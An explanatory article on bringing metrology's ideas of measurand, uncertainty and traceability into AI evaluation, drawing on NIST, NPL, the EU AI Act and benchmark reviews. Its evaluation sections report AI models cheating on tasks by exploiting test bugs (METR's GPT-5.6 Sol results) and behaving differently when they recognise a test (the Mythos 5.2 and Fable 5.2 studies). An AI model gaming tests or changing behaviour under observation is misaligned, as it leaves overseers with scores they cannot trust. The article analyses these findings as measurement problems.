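# Metrology and the measurement of AI systems

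## What metrology is and who wants it for AI evaluation

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. It supplies the definitions, reference standards and rules for stating uncertainty that let a pharmacist in one country rely on a weight measured in another. Metrologists work mostly on physical and chemical quantities such as mass, time, temperature and concentration. In recent years, government laboratories, AI researchers and legislators have proposed applying metrology to the evaluation of AI systems. In such an evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, scores the answers and draws a conclusion about what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies and governments now use these scores when they decide whether to release or restrict a model. But two evaluators who test the same model for the same ability can report different numbers, and they have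 no agreed way to find out which number is wrong, or by how much.

### The vocabulary

Metrologists take their terms from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published the third edition (JCGM, 2012). In this committee, eight international bodies, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and the standards organization ISO, agree on the field's basic documents. An everyday example makes the terms easier to follow. A shopper puts a bag of apples on a shop scale and reads 1.000 kg.

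A *quantity* is a property whose size people can express as a number together with a reference. The reference is usually a *unit*, an agreed amount of the same kind of quantity, such as the kilogram for mass. JCGM also lets a measurement procedure or a reference material serve as the reference, which matters to anyone who hopes to apply these definitions to AI scores. For example, a technician measures Rockwell C hardness by pressing a specified diamond cone into steel under specified loads and reading off a number. The number puts steels in order and relates to other quantities only empirically, yet it counts as a quantity. A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) looks much more like Rockwell hardness than like mass.

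The *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, and defining it takes more detail than people expect. "The mass of the apples" does not specify whether to include the bag or whether the apples are wet, and a better scale cannot settle either question. Metrologists call the uncertainty left by an incomplete definition *definitional uncertainty*, and the total uncertainty of a result cannot be smaller. In most physical work, definitional uncertainty is so small that the standard method for calculating uncertainty treats it as negligible. Nobody has shown that this assumption is safe for a measurand like "ability at mathematical reasoning".

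*Measurement uncertainty* is the spread of values that one can reasonably assign to the measurand, given what one knows. *Standard uncertainty* is that spread expressed as a standard deviation. Uncertainty differs from error, which is the distance between a result and the true value, because the people measuring do not know the true value. In an older tradition, metrologists aimed for the best estimate of the true value and kept random and systematic errors separate, with no rule for combining them. Under the present approach, as JCGM describes it, they aim for an interval of reasonable values.

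*Calibrating* an instrument means establishing how its readings relate to known reference values, with the uncertainties of both. If a shop scale reads 1.005 kg for a certified 1 kg weight, the calibration yields a correction of minus 5 g and an uncertainty for that correction. AI researchers use the same word for a different property, probabilistic calibration. A model is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A model can have this property even if the benchmark that tests it has never been calibrated in the metrologist's sense.

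Finally, a measurement result has *traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference and every calibration in the chain contributes to the stated uncertainty. Owning an expensive instrument does not make a result traceable. A BIPM declaration on traceability points out that the concept combines the previous two. According to JCGM's entry on metrological traceability, the reference can be the definition of a unit in its practical realization, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. The trade magazine Quality Digest notes that the definition does not specify where the chain must end.

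### One chain, from a shop scale to the Planck constant

For mass, the chain ends in a constant of nature. An inspector tests the shop scale with a 1 kg test weight. A calibration laboratory has compared that weight with its own reference weight on a more sensitive balance. Staff at the national measurement institute have compared the laboratory's reference weight with the institute's working standards. Those standards wear with regular use, so the staff occasionally check them against a national standard that they handle as little as possible.

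The national standard used to get its value from one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris, which was the kilogram by definition. On 20 May 2019 a revision of the International System of Units (SI) replaced the cylinder with a fixed value for the Planck constant, *h*, of exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. The SI already defines the metre and the second, so fixing *h* defines the kilogram.

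Turning that definition into a piece of metal takes an instrument such as the Kibble balance, which works in two steps. The operator balances the weight of a mass *m* against the force on a coil that carries a current *I* in a magnetic field:

*mg* = *BLI*

Here *g* is the local acceleration of gravity, *B* the strength of the field and *L* the length of the wire. The operator then moves the same coil through the same field at a speed *v* and reads the voltage that this induces:

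*U* = *BLv*

*B* and *L* are very hard to measure, but both equations contain their product, so combining the equations eliminates it and gives *m* = *UI*/(*gv*). Quantum electrical standards give the voltage *U* and the current *I* in terms of the Planck constant *h*, so the operator has measured the mass in terms of *h* too.

Even here, the laboratories' realizations of the kilogram differ enough that, since February 2021, they have used a consensus value with a standard uncertainty of 0.020 mg. The table follows a 1 kg weight down the chain from that value. The figures below the top row are illustrative but realistic in size.

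| Link | Standard uncertainty this step adds | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus value of the kilogram | 0.020 mg | 0.020 mg |
| National standard | 0.010 mg | 0.022 mg |
| Working standard of the national institute | 0.030 mg | 0.037 mg |
| Reference weight of a calibration laboratory | 0.15 mg | 0.15 mg |
| Inspector's test weight | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Shop scale that displays steps of 5 g | 1,400 mg | 1,400 mg |

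The uncertainty grows because each calibration is a comparison. The mass of the lower weight equals the mass of the reference plus a measured difference, and if the two uncertainties are independent, their squares add:

*u*²(lower) = *u*²(reference) + *u*²(comparison)

Neither term can be negative, so no weight can have a smaller uncertainty than the one above it. Repeating the comparison a thousand times will shrink the second term but not the first. Some steps in the table seem to add nothing because the contributions are squared before they are summed, which makes 5 mg negligible beside 1,400 mg.

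The shopper's result is about 70,000 times less certain than the consensus value, and a better Kibble balance would not improve it. The upper links give the shopper a common reference. Shops in Lyon and Nairobi weigh in the same kilogram, and each can state how far off its reading might be.

The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) gives the standard method for calculating and stating measurement uncertainty, so that one laboratory can use another's stated uncertainty when calculating its own. National measurement institutes, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, maintain their countries' measurement standards, calibrate the standards of other laboratories and compare their own with those of institutes abroad.

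### Who asks for this in AI

NIST has tested AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, and by its own count has run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of systems. In the draft *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (AIME, 2021), a NIST planning team wrote that it did not believe anyone could develop one meaningful metric for all of AI. There are too many applications in too many settings, and people may want to know several properties of a single system. Trustworthiness, for instance, has components such as accuracy, privacy and safety, whose importance depends on where the system is used. The team therefore planned fundamental research on metrology, plus evaluations for the applications that needed them most.

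This is consistent with metrology, which has no single measure for physical objects either. An apple has a mass, a temperature and a sugar content, but no overall magnitude. The AIME position does imply that a metrologist can't answer "how safe is this model?" with one number and an error bar, because someone first has to choose which property to measure.

The calls that followed differ in how much of metrology they would bring into AI evaluation. A practical way to compare them is to check whether an evaluator who complied would have to state a measurand, attach an uncertainty, or link the result to a reference that others share. A call that requires none of these uses metrology's reputation but little of its practice.

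NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, meets two of the three criteria. "Measure" is one of its four functions, alongside "Govern", "Map" and "Manage". Under "Measure", an organization picks metrics for its most significant risks and documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. It tests the system for the characteristics of trustworthy AI, tracks risks over time and collects feedback on whether the measurements are useful. NIST also wants test results to include measures of uncertainty. Recording what one has not measured is good metrological practice, and evaluators could adopt it immediately with almost no effort.

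Researchers have made similar demands. In January 2024, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published "We Need a Science of Evals". Apollo objected that companies and governments were starting to base high-stakes decisions on evaluations whose results can change substantially with small changes in the wording of a prompt. It wanted evaluators to be able to state exactly what a test measures, how much of the relevant behavior it covers and how much statistical confidence the result deserves. The post uses little of metrologists' terminology, but an evaluator who followed it would state a measurand and an uncertainty.

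"Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems" (2025), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, draws three lessons from the safety testing of vehicles, aircraft and medicines: metrics have to bear on real-world performance, evaluators have to keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and shared norms. This is a call for safety engineering more than for metrology. A crash-test engineer cares most about whether the test predicts what happens on the road, but a metrologist can measure a quantity flawlessly even if it predicts nothing.

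The call that comes closest to metrology's own language is a blog post from NIST's center for testing advanced AI models, originally the US AI Safety Institute and by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman, with CAISI's Applied Systems Team, wrote that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The post appeared after July 2025, when the White House published the AI Action Plan it quotes, and before CAISI changed its name again in the fall of 2026. According to the post, the plan puts NIST in charge of developing a science of AI measurement and evaluation. This mandate is useful, but it gives evaluators no steps to take.

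Keller and colleagues supplied the content, in the form of 21 open questions under ten topics. Several concern construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept that it is supposed to measure: accuracy on a set of math problems, they point out, is a different thing from mathematical reasoning. Others are narrower:

- How can an evaluator find out how far a benchmark's questions overlap with the data that developers trained the model on?
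- When is it sound to let one AI system grade another?
- What is the right human baseline for a diagnostic tool?
- How well do tests before deployment predict what happens after it?

The most metrological of the calls contains only one question on uncertainty, a broad one about how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate its sources. It doesn't mention instrument calibration or traceability. The closest it comes is a question about how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations. Traceability solves that problem for mass by making a kilogram in Lyon equal a kilogram in Nairobi. The omission is understandable, since no one has yet proposed what an AI score should be traceable to.

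Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 gives metrologists a role by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also obliges the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". The article leaves the method for measuring accuracy to later work and does not require providers to state an uncertainty. Two providers could each declare 94% accuracy from test sets of quite different difficulty, and a buyer would have no way to compare them.

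Some of what national metrology institutes publish is closer to advertising. When the British government announced a new Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026, NPL, which was to lead it, wrote that metrology would give the country "a distinct competitive advantage", but did not mention defining a measurand or quantifying uncertainty. In its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL likewise claims a leading role for such institutes in building confidence in AI. They may well deserve that role, but their record in physics is evidence that their staff are careful, not that their methods will work for AI.

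### What exists by December 2026

NPL has since given more detail about the centre, and scheduled its launch for 10 November 2026 at NPL's site in Teddington. The event page, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, listed methods for defining what is being measured, quantifying uncertainty and producing evidence about how systems perform in practice. NPL planned three lines of work: the measurement science itself, support for companies that develop and try out assurance techniques, and coordination across the sector. Two of its scientists were due to speak about measurement protocols for AI. Such protocols are a better sign than a mission statement because they are specific enough for a second laboratory to follow, correctly or incorrectly. NPL receives a modest £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030, according to the contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the British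 government's procurement site.

Governments have also reorganized their cooperation around measurement. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have agreed on some substantive points about measurement, though a skeptic might suspect that the name was changed to drop the word "safety". *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published, is the members' account of their 2025 meeting in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators must specify what they are testing for before they build the test, that others should be able to replicate the results,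 and that uncertainty estimates are critical. They did not settle how flexible a reporting template should be, or how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and surrounding software, as opposed to the model alone.

NIST's *Metrology Center* is an online catalogue of metrics and test methods. Each entry has a short definition, references, tags that link it to the Risk Management Framework and, in some cases, links to software. Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose an entry, and reviews are public. NIST states that listing a method does not mean it has endorsed the method, validated it or judged it suitable. The catalogue is a handy reference for evaluators and includes, for example, the formula for agreement between two human graders. However, the entry format has no separate field for uncertainty and no field for a reference value against which users could check their own implementation.

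The catalogue still has two different definitions of "Attack Success Rate". The privacy entry defines it as the fraction of test cases in which an adversary correctly links a person's identity or sensitive attributes to a model or dataset, and the security entry defines it as the percentage of adversarial inputs that the model misclassifies. Both definitions are sensible, so an evaluator who reports an attack success rate of 12% without specifying which one was used has not stated a measurand.

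In the phrase "trustworthy SI" on NIST's pages, "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", not the International System of Units. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that both abbreviations still appeared on agency websites. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with a mandate to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where "SI" again means Super Intelligence.

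The JCGM, the committee behind the VIM and the GUM, has moved more slowly. According to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), the working group in charge of the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. Its members left thinking that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters when an AI system classifies things. Metrologists also disagree about their own terms. The GUM group had proposed redefining measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after a measurement. Of the roughly 450 people who gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favor, but half also wanted more justification, and the vocabulary group kept the old definition.

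JCGM has extended the vocabulary to new fields before. It wrote the third edition of the VIM partly to cover chemistry and laboratory medicine for the first time. The draft fourth edition, which JCGM decided in January 2026 to put to a vote of its member organizations, covers nominal properties at greater length. These are properties, such as the color of a paint sample, that have a category but no magnitude. Many AI systems produce outputs of this kind.

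## Defining what a test measures

### A steel rod and a math test

Before choosing an instrument, a metrologist has to define the measurand, the quantity to be measured. The JCGM's vocabulary uses the length of a steel rod as an example. A one-metre steel rod grows by about 11.5 micrometres for every degree Celsius that it warms, so "the length of the rod" describes a range of lengths unless the temperature is specified. In a workshop that drifts between 18 °C and 25 °C, this range, called the definitional uncertainty, is about 80 micrometres wide, and even a laser instrument that resolves a tenth of a micrometre cannot narrow it.

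Engineers by convention state lengths at 20 °C, so a technician who measures the rod at 23 °C can subtract 3 × 11.5 = 34.5 micrometres and report its length at 20 °C. Some ambiguity remains in the definition, because the end faces are never perfectly parallel and the rod is slightly longer along some lines than along others. Metrologists stop adding detail once the ambiguity is small compared with the accuracy they need, and carpentry needs so little accuracy that a carpenter can ignore the temperature.

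"Mathematical reasoning" leaves far more undefined than the rod example does. The term doesn't specify which problems count, whether the model may use a calculator, how many attempts it gets, or whether a correct answer with a faulty derivation earns the point. An evaluator can settle these questions by measuring something narrower, such as the share of 500 listed problems that the model answers correctly on the first attempt, with a fixed prompt and no calculator. That quantity has almost no definitional uncertainty, but hardly anyone wants to know it for its own sake. People want to know about mathematical reasoning, so the evaluator needs an argument connecting the score to that broader ability.

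A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure for reasons that are easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition taken without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the benchmark would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

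The evaluator also has to decide whether the measurand is what a model typically does or the best it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests, says the choice depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator should hold the prompt constant to find out whether it works better for one model than for another, but may need to adjust the prompt for a model to find the upper limit of that model's ability. Two laboratories that choose differently are measuring different quantities, even if they use the same problems.

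### How evaluators argue for construct validity

Psychologists had to define what their tests measured long before AI researchers did. They wanted to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and called these *constructs*. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Evaluators establish this by collecting several kinds of evidence, because any one kind can mislead.

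One question is whether a test covers the important parts of the construct. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that finds questions relevant to a described use across more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of available questions dropped sharply. A high "programming" score on such benchmarks may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python.

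Another kind concerns agreement between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains it with the many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. If they all measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model. With scores measured from their average,

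*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, *θ*ᵢ is the model's unobserved ability, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the benchmark responds to that ability, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score, including effects specific to the benchmark. If the *ε*ᵢⱼ are independent across benchmarks, two benchmarks can correlate only through *θ*. The equation does not specify which ability *θ* is. Larger and newer language models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two math benchmarks would correlate even if both mostly measured general ability. For language models, discriminant evidence is therefore more informative than convergent evidence, but it is also harder to get.

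Tests of the same knowledge sometimes fail to converge. Diddee and colleagues found that the top-ranked models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom on questions about the same religion from another benchmark. For the second set of questions, models had to complete a text, so the change of format may explain some of the reversal. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about Hinduism would still not know which ranking to trust.

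Evaluators can also check whether scores predict performance in real use. This check gives the most direct evidence for practical decisions, but it takes the most work.

### What 445 benchmarks do

Bean and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers coded each paper for how it defined the phenomenon, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

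About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever datasets were easily available. Of the benchmarks, 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

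These percentages are uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which often matter most in decisions about frontier models. Even so, the percentages don't need to be exact to show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

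Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | States its scope clearly, but does not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Also requires arithmetic; its makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
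| Make the tasks representative | Varied questions, checked by people, but no rewordings of the same question |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All questions are new |
| Prepare for contamination (test questions in the training data) | Has no secret reserve of questions; models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
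| Analyze the errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Explains how it improves on older problem sets, but not how math problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math. Its support for claims about "logical reasoning" is weaker. Validity therefore depends on the claim a test is used to support, and calling a benchmark "valid" is incomplete without naming that claim.

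The network's guide repeats several of these recommendations almost word for word and warns that evaluators who automate grading tend to drift toward constructs that a machine can score easily, whether or not those are the ones they care about. Exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the stored one, was by far the most common scoring method in the review, and 81% of the benchmarks used it at least in part.

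### One model, three time horizons

A well-designed set of tasks can still leave the measurand undefined if the evaluator has not decided what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR reports its results as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an even chance of succeeding. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

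*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *β* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half. The hours are human time, and a model may finish an 11-hour task much faster. Whether human hours are a sound unit of capability is a separate question.

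METR often detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
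|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Changing the rule from failure to success multiplies the result by at least 24. The sampling error of the standard estimate, which comes from using a limited number of tasks and runs, is much smaller. Its interval runs from a little less than half the estimate to 3.5 times the estimate, and even the middle figure of 71 hours lies well outside that interval. Reporting only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would therefore leave out the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of rule.

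More runs would narrow the interval around 11.3 hours, but the choice between the rows depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know how much work the model will complete within the rules should count cheating as failure. This may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at software with skill at defeating the test, and it puts the result beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around 11.3 hours is so wide.

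METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR was right to publish all three numbers and so show how much of the uncertainty was definitional, which few evaluators do.

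### When a model may recognize the test

METR could see the cheating it had to classify. Defining the measurand is harder if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, since the score then measures how the model behaves under test and the evaluator wants to know how it behaves in use.

"Evaluation awareness" is a measurand that needs defining. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it comes from different tests and uses a stricter definition. Anthropic counts a transcript only if the model's internal states connect its recognition of the evaluation to a concrete choice, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*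 (2026).

A model can recognize a test without acting on it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions.

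In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) found an effect in the more familiar direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's than it seems to, because the added line gave the model a hint about the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

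Physical instruments also disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools the soup, and a voltmeter draws a small current that lowers the voltage it measures. Engineers accept this because they can correct for it. For example, if a source has an internal resistance of 10,000 ohms and the voltmeter has a resistance of 1,000,000 ohms, the engineer multiplies the reading by 1.01 to recover the undisturbed voltage.

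The reply is right that a disturbance does not by itself make measurement impossible. But the voltmeter correction works because the engineer knows the law that governs the disturbance and can measure both resistances separately. To make a similar correction, an evaluator would need to know how often the model recognizes the test, in which direction recognition changes its behavior and by how much, with an uncertainty for each. cheema complains that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. The results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggest that a correction measured on one version may be useless for the next.

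A model's overall rate of misbehavior can differ greatly from its rate when it does not recognize that it is being tested. Suppose that a model recognizes 95 of 100 tests as tests and misbehaves in 3 of the 100. Its overall rate is 3%, but its observed rate on the five tests it did not recognize could be anywhere from zero, if none of the three cases are among them, to 60%, if all three are. An evaluator who could reliably sort the tests into recognized and unrecognized could calculate that rate, but a model may not mention that it suspects a test.

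To estimate a correction, evaluators need a record of how models behave in real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a forum post, argues that validating even indirect signs of recognition, such as a model's written reasoning or its internal activity, requires data from deployment. OpenAI uses such data as ground truth. Its researchers took about 100,000 older public conversations, had five recent models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behavior with their best estimates from actual use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, researchers removed identifying details from recent real conversations and replayed them with an unreleased model, so that the test would resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

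This is the closest thing evaluators have to a reference value for behavior. It works best for behavior common enough to appear in the logs. The rare, high-stakes situations that worry safety researchers most are largely absent from the logs, which outside evaluators usually do not have.

### Training compute, a quantity defined by rule

Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a quantity that engineers can count. The EU AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties.

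A common estimate for a standard language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

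*C* ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

An engineer can check this independently. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 26 days to do the job, and the computing center's records show whether they ran that long. Evaluators have no comparable independent way to check a model's time horizon.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers choose their own estimation method, provided that they judge the result accurate to within 30%. For this model, that gives a range of 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which includes the threshold. A provider could therefore honestly report a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it. Metrologists who test products against legal limits often deal with such uncertainty by adding a safety margin, called a guard band. Here, a provider would have to report less than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to be safely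 under the threshold.

An estimate of training compute also depends on what counts as training. According to the recitals of the AI Act, training compute includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning. Suppose a model of the same size had written 6 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Writing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ in total. Including them raises the estimate from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.02 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the threshold of 10²⁵ although the model itself has not changed. A written rule can settle what to include in training compute, but it would not settle what "mathematical reasoning" is.

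By using training compute, legislators get a better-defined measure but lose some construct validity, because they care about what a model can do and compute is only a proxy for that. Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in ability if one developer has better data or methods.

### Measuring use in context

NIST has been moving toward measuring quantities that are closer to what people care about but harder to define. Its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests systems at three levels, as described in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In model testing, evaluators check whether a system performs as its maker says. In red-teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it in realistic scenarios. The pilot, ARIA 0.1, covers language models.

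ARIA's evaluators combine expert annotations with feedback from the testers and arrange the results in a tree, so a reader can look at one behavior or at a single overall score. NIST plans to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. This is sensible for an agency deciding whether to buy a system, but two agencies could then observe identical behavior and report different scores, so each would have to publish its weights with the result.

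*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft from NIST, takes customization further. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to design an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The Blocks are the nearest thing in the framework to a measurand, and results from two organizations will be comparable only if both define their Blocks in the same way. NIST also asked the public to comment on its definitions of the four TEVV terms, which were not yet settled.

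On 24 November 2026, CAISSI opened a draft on a still more difficult quantity for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system, compared with what they could do otherwise, for example with an internet search. In the simplest design, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the system and subtract one group's average result from the other's:

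uplift = (average result with AI) − (average result without AI)

When a test measures uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance at a task, the measurand depends on the people as well as the model. If a model raises beginners' success rate at a laboratory task from 10% to 40% and experts' from 90% to 92%, its uplift is 30 percentage points for beginners and 2 for experts. A complete definition has to specify who the participants are, how much training and time they get, and which task they attempt. Keller and colleagues listed measuring uplift in physical tasks, such as realistic biological laboratory work, among their open questions.

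Researchers also need to define the comparison group. A group without AI used to be easy to arrange, but search engines now answer many questions with AI-generated text. If researchers let the comparison group use ordinary internet search, the measured uplift of the same model can shrink from one year to the next because search has improved.

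## Working out the uncertainty of a score

### The procedure in the GUM

Once an evaluator has defined the measurand, the test produces a number, such as 80% of 200 questions right, and the next step is to find its uncertainty. Metrologists work this out with the procedure in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), whose subtitle gives the GUM its name:

1. Write an equation, the *measurement model*, that relates the measurand to every input that noticeably affects the result.
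2. Estimate each input, and correct for known systematic effects, which push every reading the same way.
3. Give each estimate a standard uncertainty.
4. Combine these into one standard uncertainty for the result.
5. If users need an interval, multiply the combined figure by a *coverage factor*, usually between 2 and 3, to get an *expanded uncertainty*.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, and list the inputs so that others can redo the calculation.

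There are two ways to do step 3. A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. If *n* independent readings have a standard deviation *s*, their average has a standard uncertainty of *s*/√*n*. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or long experience with an instrument. If a technician knows only that a value lies within a distance *a* of the estimate, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3. JCGM points out that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, which is also imprecise when there are few readings. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings, for example, is itself uncertain by about 24%.

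Every correction has its own uncertainty, which goes into the calculation like any other. JCGM advises against leaving a known bias in the result and enlarging the uncertainty to cover it. The procedure does not account for effects that nobody has noticed.

If the inputs are independent, their contributions add as squares, as they do along the chain of weights:

*u*²(*y*) = *c*₁²*u*²(*x*₁) + *c*₂²*u*²(*x*₂) + …

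Here *y* is the result, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the inputs, and each *c* is how much *y* changes when the corresponding input changes by one unit.

The formula fails when inputs share an error. In an example from JCGM, a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The formula gives an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. But an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the right answer is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. An evaluator who averages ten subject tests scored by one AI grader has the same problem, because an error the grader makes on all ten tests does not average out. The GUM has a longer formula for these cases, with a term for each pair of correlated inputs.

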